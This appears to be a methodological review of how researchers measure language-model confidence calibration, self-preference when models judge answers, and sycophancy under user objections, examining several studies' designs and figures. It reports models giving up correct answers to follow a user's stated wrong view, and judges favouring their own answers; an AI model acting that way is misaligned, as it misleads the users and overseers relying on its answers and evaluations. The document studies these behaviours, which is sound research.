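The shorter scale reduces the error by about 0.03 when answers are grouped into confidence ranges of equal width, but by only 0.003 when each group has the same number of answers. Dai and Wang also found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on the shorter scale. Grouping doesn't affect that measure, so the benefit is probably real but small.

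Changing a scale's range can reverse the direction of the measured bias. On a scale from 60 to 100, Dai and Wang counted 60 as 0% and 100 as 100%, which makes 90 equal to 75%. A model that is right 80% of the time and writes "90" regardless of the scale would be overconfident by 10 points on the usual 0–100 scale and underconfident by 5 on this one. Models do tend to favor particular numbers; on the 60–100 scale, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered only 3.1% of the range.

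The label on the lowest value of a confidence scale can also affect the score. Dai and Wang described that value as "no confidence at all". On a four-choice question, a model could reasonably use it for a pure guess, which is right 25% of the time, and the model would then appear underconfident by 25 points.

### Turning words into numbers

When a model states its confidence in words, researchers have to assign a number to each phrase. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* offered models seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them equally from 0 to 1, so "high" counted as 0.83 and "very high" as 1.0. Under this coding, a model that is right on 92% of the answers it labels "very high" is overconfident by 8 percentage points. If researchers instead split the scale into seven equal bands and use the midpoint of each, "very high" becomes 93% and the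 gap shrinks to 1 point. Coding "very high" as 1.0 also means that a model can't be scored as underconfident on answers with that label.

One solution is to tell the model what the words mean. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases with their numeric ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "Highly likely" and 0.9 to 1.0 for "Almost certain". Another is to use the meanings people give to the words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions.

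Models don't attach quite the same numbers to words as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models for the probability that each of 11 expressions conveys. The models ranked the expressions much as people do but generally gave higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a model uses "possible" to mean 51%, and 51% of the answers it describes that way are right, it is well calibrated, but a test that scores the word at the human average will make it look underconfident by 14 points.

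Coding phrases by their human meanings suits a study of whether a model's wording misleads its readers. Coding them by the model's own meanings suits a study of whether its confidence is consistent with its accuracy, but only if those meanings are stable. Petridis and colleagues checked stability by giving models a number, asking for a matching phrase and then asking, in a separate query, what number the phrase represents, and a few models did no better than chance.

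*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often answers with strongly confident phrases were wrong, instead of using numerical confidence ratings. Across five languages, the error rate was 15% for GPT-4o and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. This method still implicitly assigns an accuracy level to each phrase, because a 15% error rate shows overconfidence only if the phrase means more than 85% accuracy. The error rate also rises with the difficulty of the questions.

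Models' expressions of confidence also vary by language. GPT-4o used strong phrases in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones, while most of its Japanese answers contained weak phrases such as "I think". Rathi and colleagues found that these differences broadly match how speakers of each language write. Researchers who assign the same confidence value to a phrase and its translation could therefore mistake a convention of the language for a difference in confidence.

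### Token probabilities after written reasoning

Token probabilities don't have to be converted from words into numbers and are rarely round numbers, but they stop measuring confidence in an answer once the model has written that answer. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of C as the final answer will be close to 1, whether or not C is correct.

Suppose a model reasons its way to A in 60% of runs and to B in the other 40%, and that after the reasoning it gives the chosen letter a token probability of 99%. Its overall probability of answering A is

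0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60.

Yet the token probability is 99% in every run. The uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model produces, so measuring the token probability at the end of one run misses it. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence but recognised that the comparison would have this problem, because nearly all their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer.

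Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested the explanation in *The Cost of Reasoning*, using models that answer questions about images. They scored how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On 3,900 questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B named its final answer in its reasoning, the answer's token probability scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. They then hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same answer, which raised the score to 0.475. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so the mentions caused most of the drop.

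A model's final answer can be largely settled well before the last line of its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through the reasoning of text-only models and found that it usually jumped abruptly and then stayed high. For one Gemma 4 model, the jump often came in the first quarter of the reasoning.

A token probability read before any reasoning describes a model that answers without reasoning, so it is better to generate the reasoning and answer several times and count how often the answers agree. Welch and colleagues measured agreement among ten samples and found that prompting for reasoning improved its ranking score on three of four sets of questions, including a rise from 0.345 to 0.684 on visual mathematics. On the fourth, identifying breeds of pets, the score fell from 0.525 to 0.264. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake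 that the model makes every time.

### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

The formats discussed so far are all meant to measure the probability of being right. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) instead compared two quantities with different units. In one test, 24 models rated 15 statements about altruism from 1 to 7. The mean rating was 5.65, which Andric rescaled to (5.65 − 1) / 6 = 77.5%. In the other test, the models chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 scenarios, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it, and picked the generous option 65.6% of the time. Andric subtracted 65.6% from 77.5% and called the 11.9-point difference overconfidence.

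A rating of 5.65 out of 7 shows how strongly a model agrees with some statements, but it doesn't predict that the model will be generous in 77.5% of choices. The behavioural rate also depends on which choices the test contains. If Andric replaced three scenarios in which a model always picks the selfish option with three in which it always picks the generous one, the model's rate would rise by almost 18 points without any change in the model, and a gap of +12 would become −6.

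Yes-bias could also raise the questionnaire score. The paper appears to reverse the scoring of three of the 15 statements to guard against this, but that is too few, since a model that answered 6 to everything would still score 70%. Andric acknowledges that the scenarios, in which the model advised a friend, measured what it recommends to others and not what it would do itself.

The subtraction would be meaningful if both numbers counted the same thing. A researcher could show a model the 17 scenarios and ask in how many it will pick the generous option, then have it make the choices in separate conversations. A model that predicted 13 and picked 11 would have overestimated its generosity by 12 percentage points. Andric recommends a similar test in which models predict their own behaviour, but the study didn't run one.

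Two measures don't need to share a unit to be correlated, so the existing data can still show whether models that rate themselves as more altruistic also choose more generously. With only 24 models, the correlation was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

### Asking for several estimates

Some researchers have tried to improve a model's judgments by asking for several estimates and averaging them. Averaging reduces errors that differ between estimates but leaves any error they share. If single estimates have a typical random error of 10 points, the average of five independent ones has a typical error of about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average is still off by about 9.6 points. Estimates that a model writes one after another in a single reply are unlikely to be independent.

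*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared a prompt asking for a single number with one asking for five estimates with weights. It tested six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on tasks covering five well-known biases, such as anchoring (being drawn toward an irrelevant number) and hindsight. For example, when asked for a single number, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

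Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one of those effects was larger than the minimum Jhang had set for practical importance, and it was an increase in error. When gpt-oss-120b already had information that an outcome had happened, asking for five estimates lowered its confidence in that outcome.

A follow-up experiment tested the effect of asking models for weights separately from the effect of using those weights. Asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. Using the weights when averaging the estimates, instead of ignoring them, changed the errors by less than 0.07 points. The added error therefore came from asking for weights, which changed the estimates the models produced.

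Jhang also tried shorter response scales on problems with a known correct probability. On these scales, the models repeated a percentage from the question less often, but their answers were less accurate. The 0–20 scale that did well in Dai and Wang's tests may therefore be a poor choice for other tasks.

### Comparing at least two formats

No response format is neutral, so researchers should measure confidence in at least two formats and report whether the direction of the bias and the ranking of the models are the same in each. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides the data for this check. Six models rated each of the four options on multiple-choice questions in three formats. The table shows each model's ECE, with its rank in brackets.

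| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 (1) | 0.41 (1) | 0.45 (2) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.19 (2) | 0.68 (4) | 0.57 (6) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.21 (3) | 0.65 (3) | 0.54 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 (4) | 0.51 (2) | 0.44 (1) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 (5) | 0.68 (5) | 0.46 (3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 (6) | 0.71 (6) | 0.55 (5) |

Qwen3 30B ranks second best by P(True), the probability the model gives to an answer being true, but worst when models state their confidence in words. The direction of miscalibration is more stable across formats than the ranking. Only a quarter of the options were correct, so underconfidence can add at most 0.25 to the expected calibration error (ECE). Every ECE for confidence given as a percentage or in words is well above 0.25, so all six models were overconfident in both formats. For four models, the ECE for P(True) is below 0.25 and doesn't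 show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, so a study should also publish the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

Kim and Kang found similar instability when they compared stated confidence with token probability. Changing only the text before the answer reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set. They recommend that researchers publish the full prompt and the rule for marking answers correct, and claim that one measure is better only when the difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

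Some findings hold across response formats. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that asking for a bare number instead of a labelled range worsened calibration for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models were still generally better calibrated than the non-reasoning ones, and they were also better calibrated when they answered only in words.

Researchers who measure confidence in two formats should choose formats with different weaknesses. Percentages on two different scales could both cluster near the top, so a better pair is a stated percentage and the agreement among repeated answers. If a format uses words, researchers should decide what number each word stands for before they see the results. If one format shows overconfidence and the other shows underconfidence, researchers should say which format a claim of overconfidence is based on,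 and developers should give most weight to the format their product's users will see.

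## Judging its own answers

Developers often use a language model to judge answers from several models, which may include itself. The judge shows self-preference if it favours an answer because it wrote that answer. Overconfidence isn't enough to show self-preference, because a model may overrate other models' answers just as much as its own. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers have either changed an answer's apparent author while keeping the answer fixed, or compared answers of similar quality by different authors.

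### The same answer in a different turn

A chat model reads a conversation as turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* put the same answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how many points higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Except in the last row, the figures are averages over the six models in the paper's comparison of response formats.

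| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without answer options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's claim of up to 26% higher confidence matches the average gap, in percentage points, across the six models when they expressed confidence in words on MMLU. Individual models varied more. On the same questions, the gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B when it gave percentages and 46 points for Qwen3 30B when it used words.

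On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers inserted each of the four options in the assistant's turn, whether or not the model had chosen it. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's, depending on the response format. Four incompatible answers can't all be the model's own work, so the higher confidence in the assistant's turn must depend on where the answer appears.

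An unbiased model might also show a gap. The six models get between 58% and 83% of these questions right, so answers in the assistant's turn would normally be correct at least 58% of the time. In the experiment, only 25% of them were correct. If a model expects its own answers to be right 70% of the time and, knowing nothing about the user's source, gives the user's answer a 50% chance of being right, it will show a 20-point gap without favoring itself. The gap should be smaller if the model can check the answer itself, because knowing who gave the answer then adds little information.

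The gap could also come from extra doubt about users. The study also tested the models on plain text, without the markers that divide a conversation into turns, which gives a rough neutral point. The table shows the average ECE on MMLU. Because so few of the options are correct, a higher ECE mostly reflects higher confidence.

| Format | Plain text | Answer in assistant's turn | Answer in user's turn |
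|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Words | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

In all three formats, the error is about the same for answers in the assistant's turn as for answers in plain text, and lower for answers in the user's turn. Most of the "ownership" gap may therefore come from caution about the user's answer. However, plain text is an unusual input for a chat model, so it may not be a neutral baseline.

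The wording differed too, because the prompts for percentages and words asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" otherwise. The assistant version also required an extra turn. To separate these explanations, a test needs a condition in which the answer comes from another assistant.

### Another assistant as the author

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed 40 model versions the same text and attributed it to the model itself, to another assistant or to nobody. On a reliability scale from 1 to 7, ratings were 0.105 points higher when the text was labeled as the model's own than when it was labeled as another assistant's, a difference of less than 2% of the scale's range. Compared with no label, the "own" label raised ratings by 0.058 points and the "other assistant" label lowered them by 0.047, although the second difference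 could be due to chance.

Satla and Nagaraj also tested whether the label made models less likely to correct a mistake. In the main comparison, every model corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so no difference could appear. On a set of 60 public reasoning questions, where a difference could appear, final accuracy after a wrong suggestion differed by 0.1 percentage points between the labels in the largest group of models (95% interval −1.3 to +1.5).

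Labels had a larger effect on a task with no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each selection appeared with a true label in some runs and a false one in others.

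| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by about 0.43 points, and the real author made almost no difference. The lack of difference between real authors is partly due to the study's design, because Chae and colleagues had paired selections that the judge rated about equally without labels. The effect of the label is reliable because the selections in each row are identical.

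Comparing the labeled ratings with ratings given without labels shows where the 0.43 points came from. Six of the ten judges raised their ratings for "your own selection" and lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their ratings for their own label but didn't lower them for the other, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. GPT-5.5 left its ratings for its own label unchanged and lowered those for the other model by 0.34 points. Without the unlabeled ratings, GPT-5.5 would have appeared to overrate its own work.

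When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. They also describe a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues that used model names as labels. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, which made Claude look partial to itself and Gemini look self-critical, but the names' reputations could explain both results.

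An experiment with computer code offers some evidence that the effect does not come from the chat format alone. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated a code change as more correct when it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, but the increase was much smaller if another model had written the code. A long piece of code may contain signs of which model wrote it, while a single letter from A to D cannot, so the multiple-choice and code results may have different causes.

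### From votes for oneself to unjustified votes

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as the average probability of a vote for the judge's own answer minus that of a vote for the other one. A judge that wrote the better answer to 80 of 100 questions and always votes for the better answer would score 80 − 20 = +60 points, even though it made no mistakes.

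Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Following earlier work, they had outside models decide by majority which summary was better. They called the judge's vote for its own summary legitimate if the majority agreed with it and illegitimate if it didn't.

They also tried to remove the bias by changing the judge's internal activity as it voted. Three of their four versions reversed 97% of the illegitimate votes, but also 47% to 93% of the legitimate ones. The changes therefore pushed the judge away from its own summaries whether or not they were better. If unjustified self-preference is a separate tendency inside the model, this method didn't isolate it.

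Counting only unjustified votes can still overstate a judge's preference for its own answers, because a judge that often votes for bad answers by mistake will often vote for its own bad answers too.

### One wrong answer against another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for these mistakes. They start with questions that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer. Then they replace that answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and repeat the vote. Self-preference is the average, over all such questions, of

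P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer),

with the same reference answer as the opponent both times. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, they use answers that a majority of three outside models considered worse than the reference.

The table shows four judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Subtracting the published difference from the raw figure gives the middle column.

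| Judge | Vote for own worse answer (raw figure) | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B votes for its own worse answers most often, but a judge that picks at random would do so about half the time. It votes for other models' worse answers just as often, so its apparent self-preference disappears after the control. Qwen2.5-32B votes for its own worse answers least often because it is a better judge, yet it is twice as likely to vote for a worse answer it wrote than one another model wrote.

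Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and applied the control to 54 combinations of judge and dataset. A statistically significant preference remained in 28 of them, or 52%. (The abstract gives 51%, and the introduction says that 50% lost significance.)

They also report that the control accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 combinations, excluding the four involving news summaries. In 16 of the 50, the reduction was over 100% because the judge favoured other models' errors over its own, and those cases raise the average. Among the 28 combinations with a significant preference, the average reduction was about 75%. The percentage points of self-preference that remain after the control are more informative than either average, since a judge that guesses can show a 100% reduction without having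 had any preference to begin with.

### Mistakes a judge would make again

The control assumes that both wrong answers are equally plausible to the judge, but a model may find its own error more plausible. Suppose a judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer by solving the problem again and voting for the answer that matches its result. It repeats its earlier mistake 60% of the time and gets the right answer the other 40%. If the wrong answer is its own, that answer gets 60% of its votes. If the wrong answer is a different one, the judge's repeated mistake matches neither option, so it has to guess, and the wrong answer gets 30% of its votes. The control would show 30 points of self-preference even though the judge used no information about who wrote the answers.

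Roytburg and colleagues tested this by comparing each judge's wrong answers only with other models' answers that reached the same wrong result. Eight of the 11 judges showed no preference for their own version on average across three benchmarks, two covering mathematics and knowledge and one covering coding. The other three, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, still preferred their own by about 8 to 13 points. A repeated mistake in the final answer can't explain those three results, because both versions contained the same mistake.

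However, the check is rough. Its averages don't match the main results, even with the original set of matched answers. For example, Gemma-2-27B averages −6.8 points in the check but between +0.9 and +8.4 on the same three benchmarks in the main results. The check also can't be applied to open-ended requests, which have no single wrong result to match, so it doesn't explain Gemma-2-9B's 22.9 points. Training may have made that model both more likely to write a certain kind of answer and more likely to rate it highly.

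Results are mixed on whether reasoning before the vote strengthens the effect of repeated mistakes. It should, because the judge then works through the problem again. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's preference for its own wrong answers rose from −2.8 to +18.4 points when it reasoned first. On MMLU, reasoning lowered this preference in all five judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested.

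Even when two answers reach the same wrong result, the judge may rate its own explanation as more convincing. Earlier researchers disagreed about why. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues argued that judges favour familiar text, meaning text to which they assign a high probability. If familiarity rather than recognition is the cause, judges should favour another author's text just as much when it is equally predictable to them.

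Matching can also hide self-preference. On news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. But the summaries matched with GPT-4's came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which may have written better ones. The method ensures that both summaries lost to the same reference, but one may have lost by more.

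### Hidden authorship in newer models

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) matched answers by quality score instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions. Two answers counted as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, without being told which model wrote which. A vote counted only if the judge made the same choice when the order was reversed. The baseline was how often the judge chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

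LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. By this measure, then, language models do not generally prefer their own answers.

The baseline corrects for a judge's tendency to choose whichever answer comes first, but not for its preferences about style. If a judge makes the same choice in both orders for 80% of pairs, each of two answers from other models should win about 40% of the time. A judge that usually writes short answers and tends to choose them might choose its own answer in 60% of pairs and score 20 points above the baseline, even though it would choose another model's short answers just as often. A model that writes long answers but tends to choose short ones would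 get a negative score for the same reason.

Chae and colleagues removed differences in writing style by having models only select ready-made sentences. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on the seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to +0.06) when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

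Chae and colleagues take this as evidence that much reported self-preference is a measurement artifact. The effect varied considerably between judges, though, so the average could still hide opposite tendencies in different models, like those Yang and colleagues found. The selections did contain some trace of the model that made them, since a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But they contained none of the judge's own phrasing for it to favour, so the result doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary writing.

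## What a sycophancy score counts

In the usual test of sycophancy, a researcher asks a question, records the model's answer, objects to it and asks again. The flip rate is the share of answers that change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked "are you sure?" But an answer can change for reasons that have little to do with the user.

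### Why answers change

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and changes 24 of its answers after an objection. Its flip rate is 24%, which counts every change the same way. The model might have corrected 9 mistakes, given up 12 right answers and swapped 3 wrong answers for other wrong ones. Perhaps 10 answers would have changed anyway if the researcher had asked again without objecting.

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) separated some of these outcomes by giving 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a supposed expert's claim that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-4 chose the expert's option on 80% of the questions. Of those 80 percentage points, 54 were questions it had answered correctly without the claim, and 17 were questions on which it had chosen a different wrong option. On the remaining 9, it had presumably chosen the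 expert's option already.

Coincidence would produce about that many matches. GPT-4 got 28% of the questions wrong without the claim, and the expert's option was picked arbitrarily from the three wrong ones, so about a third of those mistakes, or 9% of all questions, should match it. Coincidence matters more for strong models. GPT-5 chose the expert's option only 4% of the time. If it got 90% of the questions right without the claim, coincidence would account for about 3 of those 4 percentage points.

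Grading errors also produce flips. The SycEval benchmark (Fanous et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o to grade answers to mathematical and medical questions before and after an objection, and counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy. If a grader mislabels 5% of answers at random, a model that never changes its mind will still have a flip rate of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, reran SycEval's strongest objection on 400 questions with GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-4o's grades produced 93 flips, where the grade changed between right and wrong after the objection. Gemini 3.8 Flash's grades of the same answers produced only 40, and 29 flips appeared in both sets of grades. GPT-4o's flips consisted of 46 apparent corrections and 47 apparent surrenders. Random grading errors would produce such a balance, because they are as likely to affect the first answer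 as the second, but real changes could also balance.

A separate judge that read the whole exchange found no sycophancy in 20 of the 40 flips in Gemini's grading. Pulipaka and colleagues checked those 20 by hand and found that nine were valid corrections. In the other 11, the model had kept its correct answer, but Gemini had marked the second version wrong because its phrasing or format differed from the reference answer.

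### When the objection includes an answer

SycEval also compares objections made before and after the model answers. On the mathematics questions, its published sycophancy rate was 61.75% when the objection came first and 56.52% when it came afterwards. Fanous and colleagues attributed the gap to timing. (They found no significant difference on the medical questions.)

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the two prompts also differ in whether the user suggests a specific answer. In the simplest version of the later objection, the user replies to the model's answer with "I think you are wrong are you sure?" and demands a concise correct answer. In the earlier one, the user asks why the answer to the question is X, where X is a specific answer. The earlier prompt includes a suggestion because a user can hardly object to an answer that doesn't exist yet without suggesting another one.

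They therefore added the missing condition, in which the model answers first and the user then says "I think the answer is X" before making the usual objection. Comparing this condition with the original late objection, which names no answer, shows the effect of naming one, and comparing it with the early objection, which does name an answer, shows the effect of timing. The outcome is the follow rate, the share of final answers that match X. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

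| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting early, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (could be chance) |

The timing effect reverses in three of the five conditions. For Llama on free-form questions, SycEval's original comparison would have shown a 12.4-point increase from objecting early, which combines a 26.8-point increase from naming with a 14.4-point decrease from timing.

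The free-form results in the table are averages over SycEval's four strengths of objection. The weakest is the bare objection, the second adds a claim of expertise, and the third and fourth add a justification and a fabricated citation. The last two already include the target answer at both times. With the new prompt, Llama's free-form follow rate rose by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the first two strengths but only by about 6 and 4 points at the last two, where the differences could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the named answer, rather than some other feature of the new prompt, caused the increase.

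Naming X raises the follow rate partly because of how the rate is defined. A model that abandons its answer after a bare objection has to guess which answer the user has in mind, and it will often guess something other than X. But naming X also increased the share of Llama's right answers that turned wrong, from 29% to 59% on multiple-choice questions.

The corrected comparison still changes the wording as well as the timing. In the late objection, the user tells the model that it is wrong, while in the early one the user only asks why X is right. The stronger wording might explain part of the reversal. The pooled rates also combine questions the model originally got right with those it got wrong. When the objection came early, Qwen3-4B followed the user on 80% of the multiple-choice questions it had originally got wrong, compared with 42% when the objection came late. On the questions it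 had got right, the rates were 7% and 1%, so its 20-point timing effect came mostly from corrections.

Gupta and colleagues tested only three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and two of the three reversals come from the same model. SycEval's published figures are for much larger commercial models and combine all four strengths of objection. The audit shows that SycEval's design can't isolate the effect of timing, but it doesn't show how much of the published 5-point gap comes from naming.

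### Where the formatting instruction goes

Tests with automatic grading usually tell the model how to format its reply. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the message objecting to the model's answer to the original question. On 36 multiple-choice questions that both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B had answered correctly, the move raised the share of answers given up after the objection by 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by about 8 points for Qwen3-4B.

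Moving the instruction from the objection to the question makes the two models look more different. On each model's full set of questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave up 33% of its right answers and Qwen3-4B gave up 8% when the instruction was in the objection. When it was in the question, they gave up 48% and 0%.

The two multiple-choice instructions differed slightly in wording, so position may not be the only cause. In the free-form test, Gupta and colleagues moved SycEval's instruction without changing its wording. Llama's follow rate fell by 5.1 points, while Qwen3-4B's changed by less than a point. The share of Llama's right answers that turned wrong fell by more, from 55% to 43%.

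The evidence is weaker for position than for naming. The difference between the two Qwen models is statistically significant when Gupta and colleagues correct for their main tests, but not when they correct for all 41 comparisons.

The instruction may have this effect because it controls how much a model writes before settling on an answer. On multiple-choice questions, when the objection ended with an instruction to give only a letter, Llama typically replied with a single character and gave up 80% of its right answers, compared with 60% when there was no formatting instruction. Qwen3-4B also replied with a single character but rarely gave up its answer, so short replies don't have the same effect on every model.

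### Asking again without objecting

A flip rate also includes answers that would have changed without any objection. Suppose a model answers A in 80% of samples and B in the other 20%, and its first answer is B. If the second answer were an independent draw, it would be A 80% of the time, and the model would appear to abandon its answer even though the user had not objected.

This is regression toward the mean, because an unusual first answer tends to be followed by the usual one. A researcher who records one random answer per question will get A most of the time, and an independent second draw will then flip only 20% of the time. Over many such questions, the expected flip rate with no pressure is

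0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

Calculating this figure from repeated samples and subtracting it isn't enough, because the second answer isn't an independent draw. The first answer is still in the conversation, and the model tends to stick to it. Huang and Zhang measured this tendency by having models answer moral questions many times and then putting one of each model's less common answers in the conversation. Independent draws would have flipped 79% of these answers, but only about 33% flipped when the researchers simply asked for a final answer.

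Suppose an objection raises the flip rate to 70%. The objection made the model 37 points more likely to flip than when the researcher just asks again, but it would seem to have made the model 9 points less likely to flip if the baseline were independent draws.

Huang and Zhang therefore use a matched control for every objection. They replay the same question and recorded answer, add one line from the user and ask for a final answer. The control omits only the user's line. They measure the effect of an objection as the flip rate with the line minus the flip rate without it. They ran about 760,000 replays with eleven leading commercial models.

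The control is better than a calculated baseline because models differ widely in how readily they change a recorded answer. On the longest arithmetic problems tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers without an objection, although independently drawn answers would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26%, and an ordinary flip rate would count all of those changes as sycophancy.

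A matched control doesn't fully remove regression, because an objection can lead a model that gave an unusual answer to return to its usual one. When the recorded answer was the less common one, a contrary opinion from the user raised the flip rate 33 to 77 points above the control in nine of ten models. But GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna changed about 39% of such answers even when the user agreed with them. Huang and Zhang conclude that flips from an unusual answer mostly reflect this return to the usual one, so their main results start from an answer on the side the model usually takes.

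### Stated opinions and bare challenges

In the main test, the model reads 240 short moral stories and judges whether each narrator acted wrongly or acceptably. The user states the opposite verdict in some replays and only disputes the answer in others. The table shows how many points each kind of user message added to the flip rate of four models.

| Model | User is "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict | User doesn't think the answer is right |
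|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

GPT-5 mini would rank as the most sycophantic of the four in a test that used only stated opinions, but near the bottom in one that used only challenges. Across ten models, the average rank correlation between an opinion line and a challenge line was −0.01, compared with 0.82 among the opinion lines and 0.88 among the challenges. Ten models are few for comparing rankings, but the result held when Huang and Zhang reworded every line and used 80 new stories.

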